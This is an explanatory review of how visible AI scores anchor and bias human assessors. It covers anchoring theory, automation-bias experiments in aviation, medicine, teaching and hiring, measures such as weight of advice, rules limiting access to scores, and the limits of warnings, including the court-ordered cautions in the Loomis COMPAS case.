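# Anchoring and automation bias when assessors can see AI scores, and rules for limiting access to them

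## What anchoring and automation bias are, and how they are measured

People who grade research, read medical scans, mark essays or screen job applicants increasingly see a computer's prediction of the answer while they work. An assessor marking a research paper out of 100 might give it about 60 on her own, but 70 if the software shows her a predicted mark of 80. We can't tell from her mark alone whether the prediction reflected a strength she had overlooked, or whether the 80 simply pulled her mark up, as a 40 would have pulled it down.

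Psychologists use the term anchoring for the pull that a number or answer already seen has on a later estimate, and automation bias for following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Both can affect assessors who see AI scores. An assessor is anyone who judges a case (a paper, scan, essay or application) and records a score or decision. An AI score is a machine's prediction of the right score or decision, given as a number, category or flag. An organisation that wants to use the information in the prediction without biasing its assessors can adopt an access rule, which sets who may see an AI score, when, and in what form.

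### Anchoring

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that got 65 gave 45. A 55-point gap between two meaningless numbers therefore produced a 20-point gap between the estimates, a little over a third as large. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

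The anchor can also come from a person's own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. Both were far below the correct answer of 40,320, because students started from the result of their first few multiplications and adjusted too little.

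Hundreds of experiments have followed. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found a large average effect (Hedges' g of 0.825, a typical gap between groups of about four fifths of a standard deviation). The effect was still large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. The analysis also suggests that the wheel experiment was unusual, because effects were smaller or absent when the number was random, described a different dimension from the one being estimated, or was encountered only incidentally.

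*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested such conditions directly in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants. Anchoring was stronger when anchors were more extreme and when people had other mental work to do. It was weaker when anchors were less informative about the answer. Incentives and a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference. The meta-analysis, by contrast, associates incentives with weaker anchoring. The metastudy deserves more trust on that point because it varied incentives directly instead of comparing experiments that differed in many other ways.

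An AI score is about as informative as an anchor can be, because it is on the right scale, concerns the case under review, and is offered as the answer. It should therefore influence assessors more than a number from a spun wheel would, and some of that influence is probably justified.

### Why estimates stay near the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by saying that people adjust too little from the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe a more exact version that later researchers developed. In this version, a person asks whether the anchor is plausible. If it is not, they move a step away and ask again, stopping at the first plausible value. Because plausible values form a range around the truth, they stop at the edge of that range closest to the anchor. Suppose an assessor would find any mark between 55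 and 72 defensible. She would stop at 72 if she started from 80, and at 55 if she started from 40.

The rival explanation is selective accessibility. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect*, argued that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind information that stays more accessible when the person makes the estimate. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* explains that this information favours the anchor because people treat the anchor as a hypothesis and look for facts that fit it. An assessor who has seen a score of 80 looks for reasons the paper deserves an 80. She finds real strengths and marks the paper honestly, but she relies on a one-sided sample of the evidence.

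Both accounts have failed some tests. If anchoring occurs because people stop adjusting too early, having less time should strengthen it. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was about half or double the true figure. Estimates were on average 1,567 kilometres longer after high hints than after low ones, but a limit of about two minutes for the whole task made no significant difference. The people under the limit did not report feeling more hurried than the others, which weakens the test. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the adjustment model, though they still expect another model of that kind to explain anchoring best. They think earlier failed tests had already falsified selective accessibility.

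The metastudy also favours adjustment over selective accessibility, along with a simpler idea about noise. When people are less sure, they would accept a wider range of answers, so an anchor can move their answer further. That fits its finding that people who felt they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring. A recent conference paper, *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, argues that both mechanisms play a part.

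Something like selective search appears when people check AI answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 106 freelancers answer two-option questions on law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. The participants, who lacked expertise in these fields, saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and then researched the question online. Afterwards they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. One-sided searching would explain this, but so would the difficulty of finding counter-evidence in an unfamiliar field.

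The dispute matters less for the design of access rules than it might seem, because on both accounts the number influences the assessor by being present before she has formed her own view, whether she starts from it or reads with it in mind. The null result for the page break suggests that moving the number to an earlier screen would not help.

### Automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers took over much of the monitoring that pilots used to do. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied the term to errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the machine's output when they should be examining the evidence themselves. A commission error is following a machine's wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite contrary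 evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine failed to report it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew simple simulated flights in which 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, called for a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could fail but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

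Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these results as percentages, with error rates of 41% against 3% for omissions and 65% for commissions. The omission result is stronger because it has a control group. There is no control group for the commission result because people working without the automation received no instructions from it to follow.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. The aid helped them on most events and hurt their performance on the few where it failed.

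Working pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

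Both errors can occur in assessment. An assessor makes the first if she repeats the AI's high score for a paper with a fatal flaw in its statistics. She makes the second if she never examines a paper's images because the software that screens for duplicates raised no flag. This second error can happen even when she sees no score.

Skitka and her colleagues offered several explanations. People may rely on a machine that is usually right because it saves effort. They also make less effort when they share a task with others, and may treat the machine as a team member who carries part of the responsibility. Finally, they may defer to the computer as an authority. The students' questionnaires fit the idea of shared responsibility best. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commissions. However, the correlation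 comes from only 39 people, and those who had followed the aid may have described the experience that way whatever their reason for following it. The questionnaires fit blind faith less well, because the students put the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%.

In another experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students, pairs made as many errors as individuals.

Automation bias could arise because people see contrary evidence and discount it, or because they never look at it. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. Seventy students read that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other, and the text stated how reliable each source was. Over 18 such choices, scored from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01. With both sources equally visible, the students mostly followed whichever was more reliable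 and showed no overall bias towards the computer. This suggests that much of automation bias comes from not looking at the contrary evidence. However, a choice on paper is far easier than one in a busy simulated cockpit, so pilots may still sometimes discount their gauges.

Anchoring can distort an estimate even when the person knows that the number is irrelevant, as anyone who watched the wheel spin must have known. It doesn't require trust in the source or neglect of the evidence, so an assessor can read the whole paper carefully and still give a score too close to 80. Automation bias occurs when people skip checks because the machine seems to have done the job already. In practice the two biases overlap. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, treats anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias.

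Anchoring and automation bias can both lead to "over-reliance", which means following the AI when it is wrong. The opposite is under-use, which means ignoring the AI when it is right. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the word "over-reliance" misleads people about causes and so leads them to the wrong remedies, such as more training. The objection is fair if the word is meant to explain the error, but the word is harmless as a label for what happened.

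### Weight of advice

The usual measure of how far advice moves someone needs three numbers: the person's first estimate, the advice, and the final estimate.

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For the assessor with a first estimate of 60, an AI score of 80 and a final mark of 70, the weight is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, meaning she moved half the distance from her estimate to the AI score. A weight of 0 means she did not move, and 1 means she adopted the AI score. A negative value means she moved away from the AI score, and a value above 1 means she moved past it.

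The formula has weaknesses, several of which Rosbach and colleagues discuss. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so those cases are dropped. When the two are close, small changes in the final mark shift the weight a lot. If the first estimate is 78, the score 80 and the final mark 76, the weight is −1, although the assessor moved only two points. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which can distort the average. An alternative divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of the move. Someone who goes from 60 down to 50 after seeing an 80 scores 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice.

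Panels with the same mean weight can also differ in how their members use the AI score. A mean of 0.5 may come from a panel on which everyone moves halfway to the AI score, or from one on which half the members copy it and the rest ignore it. Unchecked errors are a much bigger problem on the second panel.

For decisions without a scale, such as accept or reject, researchers count reversals instead. In a "negative consultation", a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. Counting these cases measures commission errors strictly, but it leaves out omissions and the errors of people who never formed a first judgement.

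*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Apparent quality was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave the advice. An AI score with a reputation for accuracy should therefore move assessors further than the same score from an unknown source.

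### When movement is a bias

None of these weights is an error in itself. A second opinion with its own information and its own mistakes is worth something, and a person who never moved would throw that away. Yaniv et al. (2012) point out that people who consult others' opinions do become more accurate, and that they would gain more if they did not favour their own view so heavily. If the paper in the example deserves a 72, the assessor's move from 60 to 70 cut her error from 12 points to 2. If it deserves a 55, the same move raised her error from 5 to 15. The weight is 0.5 in both cases. (The best weight depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the assessor.)

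Showing a bias requires a comparison, most directly between wrong advice and no advice. Some assessors judge a set of cases with a mistaken AI score in view, others judge the same cases without one, and any extra errors in the first group are caused by the score. The cockpit experiment's omission result comes from this kind of comparison, with the aid's silence counted as wrong advice. Such a comparison alone shows harm only on those cases. Whether people do worse overall with the machine also depends on how often it is right and how much it helps them when it is.

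Another test compares how far assessors move towards accurate AI scores with how far they move towards inaccurate ones. An assessor who can read the paper has evidence that could expose a bad prediction, so she should give accurate scores more weight. If she gives both the same weight, she is not using her reading of the paper to filter the advice. This counts against her only when the paper contains clues that a competent reader could use to tell good predictions from bad.

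Tversky and Kahneman's wheel is the extreme case of an anchor, because a random number should get no weight. An experimenter can apply the same idea to AI scores by randomly raising some and lowering others, then measuring how much of the artificial difference appears in the assessors' marks.

### What an access rule can vary

A rule can set when the assessor sees the AI score in each case. In a score-first workflow, she sees it with the paper from the start. In a judgement-first workflow, she records a provisional mark, sees the score, and may then revise her mark. The order affects both judgement and measurement. An organisation can calculate a weight of advice from ordinary records only in the judgement-first workflow, because only that workflow produces a first estimate. In a score-first workflow, it cannot detect the AI's influence unless it keeps a blind sample, a set of cases judged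 by people who never see the score.

The rule can also set how far into the whole exercise assessors first see AI scores. A panel might grade hundreds of papers before seeing any, as a 2022 proposal would have required for the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), the periodic national assessment of university research by expert panels. This protects against a problem that remains when assessors see each score right after marking that paper. After fifty papers, an assessor may start predicting the AI's scores and adjust her next mark before the score appears.

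Rules can also limit what assessors see. Instead of the full score, the system might show a broad band, a statement of uncertainty, or a flag that appears only when the AI and the assessor disagree. Showing less detail weakens the anchor, but showing a flag only sometimes can lead to omission errors, because assessors may take the absence of a flag as approval.

Who sees the score can also vary. A panel chair or second reader might use it to decide which marks to review, while the first assessor never sees it. The first mark then stays independent of the AI score, but whoever sees the score may be anchored by it.

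## How far a visible AI score moves expert judgement

Every access rule withholds information that may be useful. Whether this is justified depends partly on how far assessors follow AI scores that are wrong. Researchers have measured this with radiologists, pathologists, teachers and online participants, and their results range from no detectable effect to near-total agreement with the AI. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the experiments compared, so the results make sense only alongside the study designs.

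### Wrong suggestions on medical scans

The largest falls in expert accuracy come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category in BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

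Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of images when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

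The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment has no unaided baseline. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If, for example, the radiologists would have got 60% right alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and the correct ones raised it by 20. For the wrong suggestions to have done no harm, inexperienced radiologists working alone would also have had to miscategorise about 80% of those images, which is hard to believe.

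In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. The radiologists read each scan once with commercial AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software had raised a false alarm on ten of the scans, most often over a harmless loop in a blood vessel. When the AI was available, the radiologists looked at its markings before the original images. They rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

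The three inexperienced readers, all with less than a year in neuroradiology, gave the falsely flagged arteries a 1 in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of these false alarms with the AI, up from 9 without it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 ratings of 1 to 14, a drop small enough to be chance. The very experienced readers gave 19 ratings of 1 both times. The groups of three were too small to rule out a modest effect on the most experienced readers, but there was no sign of one.

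The software also helped the inexperienced readers most. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. With the AI, they correctly cleared 66% of the patients without aneurysms, down from 81%, although chance could explain the drop. Hiding the AI's markings would have prevented many of their false alarms, but they would have missed aneurysms again.

In another experiment with manipulated AI output, radiologists who saw a wrong recommendation first followed it in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*.

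### Numerical estimates in pathology

When experts give numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far their judgement moved as well as whether they ended up wrong. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

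The experts' weight of advice averaged 0.51 on the version of the measure that ignores the direction of a move. In a regression that accounts for direction, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. These figures are close to the 48% that people typically move towards advice with a good reputation, and to the 0.54 that Pálfi and colleagues found in 2022 among general practitioners using an algorithm to judge cancer risk.

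The pathology weights probably overstate the AI's influence. The experts judged each image afresh two weeks after their first estimate, and people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, which inflates the measure that ignores the direction of change. The regression has a related problem, because an expert's second estimate and the AI's prediction both tend towards the true percentage, so they would agree to some extent even if the expert ignored the AI. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without the AI, so it did not measure how much estimates would have changed anyway.

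The experts partly distinguished good predictions from bad ones. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 in the regression when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference would appear without any AI, since an unusually poor first estimate tends to improve on a second look. Still, the weight of 0.30 means that the experts could not fully disregard predictions worse than their own.

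The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. The result looks worse at the clinically important cut-off of about 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts followed the AI across this cut-off in 67 of 560 assisted judgements. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assisted judgements.

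So the predictions made the estimates more accurate on average but caused more wrong reversals than right ones. A research assessment that converts marks into grades could have the same problem, because small changes in a mark matter most near a grade boundary.

### Equally qualified job candidates

A radiologist who looks closely enough may find evidence against a wrong AI suggestion. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation with almost no such evidence. In the study, 528 online participants in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth plainly lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any scenario in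 which a participant chose him.

Participants worked once without AI and then three times with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on rates they had measured in real language models. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Without AI, participants chose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. For low-status jobs, the rates with these recommendations were 85% and 14%. A moderately biased AI that favoured White candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time led participants to favour them 75% of the time.

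The 90% figure is less extreme than it sounds because participants had to choose three people from four plausible ones. Every valid choice therefore favoured one group by two to one, and accepting both recommendations was enough to count as following the bias. In any single scenario, it was also reasonable to let the AI break a tie between equal candidates. The harm comes from the pattern across many decisions, which is hard to detect from only a few. Assessors comparing two papers of nearly equal merit are in a similar position, and a consistent bias in the AI scores could carry over into their marks.

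Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before screening and others after. The test times how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. For high-status jobs, preference for Black or Hispanic candidates over White ones was about 13 percentage points higher among participants who took the test first. For low-status jobs, their preference for Asian candidates over White ones was lower by a similar amount.

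The overall interaction between test order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the 13-point figure is only a trend. It also pools all the scenarios, including those without AI, so the test may have made participants lean against racial stereotypes in general rather than made them less likely to follow the AI.

### The same mistake from a machine and from a colleague

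People also follow wrong advice from other people. Researchers can test whether a machine's advice has more influence by keeping the advice identical and changing only its label. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a piece of student work in their own subject with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

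The score of 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh in one version, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where the fair mark was 2. Teachers could easily work out the fair mark because a list beside the work showed which of the student's five answers were correct. They then gave their own mark.

When the harsh 5 was attributed to a colleague, teachers' marks ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark. When it was attributed to the AI, they ended up 1.59 points away, a gap 14% larger. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39-point gap. With the lenient 5, the label made no significant difference. That estimate alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but a model combining the two versions found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

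The label seems to have mattered less than the number itself. Teachers who saw the harsh score could work out the fair mark from the list, which was three points away, but on average their marks moved only about half that distance, whichever label they saw. Because no group marked the work without seeing a score, some of that shortfall may come from the teachers' own marking habits.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores. The evidence for this is weak because teachers gave the ratings after marking and may have been justifying the marks they had just given. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

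Other comparisons of AI and human advice have produced mixed results. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found the opposite of the Greek result. After a wrong first reading, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if the first reader was an AI rather than a human, though they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Given this disagreement, showing assessors the score but hiding that a machine produced it would probably not help much.

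### Experience

In medicine, experience weakens the AI's influence. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced mammography readers still judged fewer than half of the images correctly, but that was more than twice the rate of the inexperienced readers. Rosbach and colleagues sorted their pathologists into four bands by years of experience, from under five to over fifteen. Reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each band, so the difference between the lowest and highest bands would be about 0.18. Experts who felt more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less.

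Experience did not have this effect outside medicine. Among the Greek teachers, the extra deference to harsh AI scores did not vary with years of teaching. It was largest among those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although some of these differences are uncertain. In the résumé experiment, hiring experience did not help predict participants' choices.

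A likely explanation is that experience helps when it gives people evidence against the AI. For example, a senior neuroradiologist can recognise a harmless loop in a vessel. Teaching experience adds little to what a list of right and wrong answers already shows, and hiring experience doesn't help someone choose between two equal candidates.

### Difficulty, time and effort

People checking AI output are more likely to miss errors that are hard to verify. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make. Each worker decided whether the suggested value was correct for each of ten tables.

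Workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the low rate may partly reflect workers who had not understood the rules. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions a similar pattern in pathology, where an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Judging the originality of a research paper is much more like applying a difficult rule than spotting a typing error.

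Time pressure slightly increased reliance on the AI in the pathology experiment. Assessors made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown, which raised mean reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 wrong reversals both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points under time pressure.

People also tend to correct an AI less often when correcting it takes more effort. Beck and colleagues asked half of the workers only to mark a suggestion as incorrect, and required the others to type in the correct value as well. The workers with the extra task made fewer corrections and let more wrong values stand. They also changed fewer values that were already correct, so their accuracy did not suffer (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared in the regression). Requiring assessors to justify every departure from the AI score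 would add similar effort, and would probably increase agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

Offering some workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, on top of £1.95 for the task, made no clear difference. Beck and colleagues think the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or that workers were already doing their best. Whether the AI's first three suggestions were all wrong or all correct also had no clear effect on how workers treated later ones.

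### Attitudes towards AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptical workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. They had an advantage in this study because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards accuracy were wrong. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could easily lower accuracy.

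Doubts about an AI don't reliably stop people from following it. In the résumé experiment, some participants rated the AI's recommendations as poor quality. When it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they were without AI. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, says in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but deferred to it more when it was harsh.

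### The direction of the error

In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were more likely than their seniors to follow an AI suggestion that placed an image in too high a category. Caution may explain some of this, since an unnecessary follow-up can seem a smaller mistake than a missed cancer. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said legal worries would push them to follow up the AI's findings even when they doubted them.

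Misses may be more dangerous. Many of the aneurysm readers assumed that the software's makers had designed it to overlook very little, and so worried little about what it might miss. Kim and colleagues did not test whether that trust was harmful. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an eye-tracking study in which a team led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham did test this in mammography. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the study's 60 examinations included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives from the AI.

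Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme read the examinations with and without AI. Sánchez reports that on cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These trained screeners may have done so badly, while the most experienced aneurysm readers resisted false alarms, because a reader can inspect the spot marked by a false alarm but has nothing to check when an alarm is missing. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

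In school marking, too, it mattered whether the visible score was too harsh or too generous, and not only because of how the score was labelled. Teachers who saw the generous score ended up about 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair mark, further than those who saw the harsh one. They may have found it easier to raise a 5 towards an 8 than to cut it to a 2. Goulas and colleagues emphasise the harsh AI scores instead, because the label changed the result there.

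### Simulated and working systems

Most of these experiments used pretend AI, and all of them exposed people to many errors.

| Experiment | Assessors | AI | Wrong or biased advice | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Simulated | 12 of 40 test images | Correct and wrong suggestions |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | Commercial software | False alarms on 10 of 20 scans | With and without AI |
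| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Working research model | Substantial errors on about half of the images | With and without AI |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Simulated | Every score | AI and human labels |
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 online participants | Simulated | 2 of 3 AI-assisted scenarios | Biased, neutral and no AI |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | Simulated | 4 of 7 scored suggestions | Versions of the task, and workers' attitudes |

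Simulation lets researchers control which errors people see, but those errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's. No patient, student or applicant depended on the answers, either. Sánchez argues that the mammography experiment shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how much it would do so in routine screening. The same limit applies to the studies with working AI, because their researchers chose cases on which it often failed. If an AI is rarely wrong, assessors may check it less, so each error could do more damage.

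A high rate of wrong alarms can be realistic, though. Kim and colleagues consider a system that detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of people without one. If 2% of people have an aneurysm, then among 1,000 people the system would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 162, so about one flag in ten would be right. (Kim and colleagues give one in nine, but their figure of 11.3% divides the true flags by the false ones instead of by all flags.) In their test set, half of the flagged scans had no false alarm, so the software's flags were more reliable there than they would be in screening.

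AI support can also bring a large overall benefit despite errors on individual cases. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

The online experiments are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how far specialists would shift their judgements, because their participants had little of the knowledge that lets a senior radiologist reject a bad suggestion. None of the experiments in the table involved people judging research. Research assessors have expert knowledge but often lack a clear right answer to check against, so neither the radiologists nor the online participants closely match them.

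Experts can follow some wrong AI advice and still use AI too little overall. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

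## What warnings and training do and do not prevent

The easiest way to reduce bias from AI scores is to leave them visible and warn assessors about their influence. A warning takes minutes to write and withholds no information. Training takes more work, but an organisation could run it once and then let assessors use the scores freely. If either worked well, there would be little need for access rules.

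A warning can make assessors rely less on an AI and still make their grades worse. Suppose an AI predicts grades for 100 papers and gets 10 wrong. An assessor copies six of the wrong grades and replaces five of the 90 right ones with wrong grades of her own, so she makes 11 errors. After a warning, she copies three of the wrong grades but replaces ten of the right ones, so she makes 13 errors. A warning helps only if it prevents more errors from over-reliance than it adds from under-use.

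### Forewarning

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), the psychologist Timothy Wilson and three colleagues warned people about anchoring and found that irrelevant numbers still influenced their estimates. The researchers concluded that anchoring is hard to avoid on purpose because it happens without people intending or noticing it.

An assessor who takes the warning seriously also has to work out how much to correct her mark. If she gives a paper 70 after seeing a predicted mark of 80, she has no record of what she would have given without the prediction. She might take off two points when the prediction had added ten, or ten when it had added nothing.

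Warnings about automation have had similar results. The students in the simulated flights followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even though the researchers had warned them that it could fail. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

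That is a strong conclusion, but it doesn't rule out training that reduces the bias without removing it. Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias largely by where people direct their attention, especially when they are juggling several tasks. On this account, a warning fails because knowing about a bias doesn't give a busy person more time or attention for checking. An assessor who remembers the warning might still skim the fortieth paper of the day because the AI score looks reasonable.

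### Cautions required by a court

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings whenever people are shown a machine's predictions. The case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The COMPAS report shows three kinds of risk as bars on a scale from one to ten.

Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS risk assessment rated him high on all three risk scales. When ruling out probation, the sentencing judge mentioned this rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process.

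The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and judges must explain what else independently supports the sentence. The court ordered that reports containing the scores list these limits together with five cautions:

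- The developer has treated the method of calculating the scores as a trade secret.
- The scores rest on data about groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy for Wisconsin's population.
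- Its developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. The cautions are reasonable grounds for doubting the tool, but they give a judge little help with a particular defendant. She learns that the score may be wrong, but not how often scores are wrong or whether this one is. Only the caution about minority offenders suggests a direction for the error, and it gives no estimate of how large the error is.

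The case also shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a score influenced someone. The sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that the score had received little or no weight. The judge may well have been right, but he saw the score before passing sentence and had no earlier decision to compare the sentence with.

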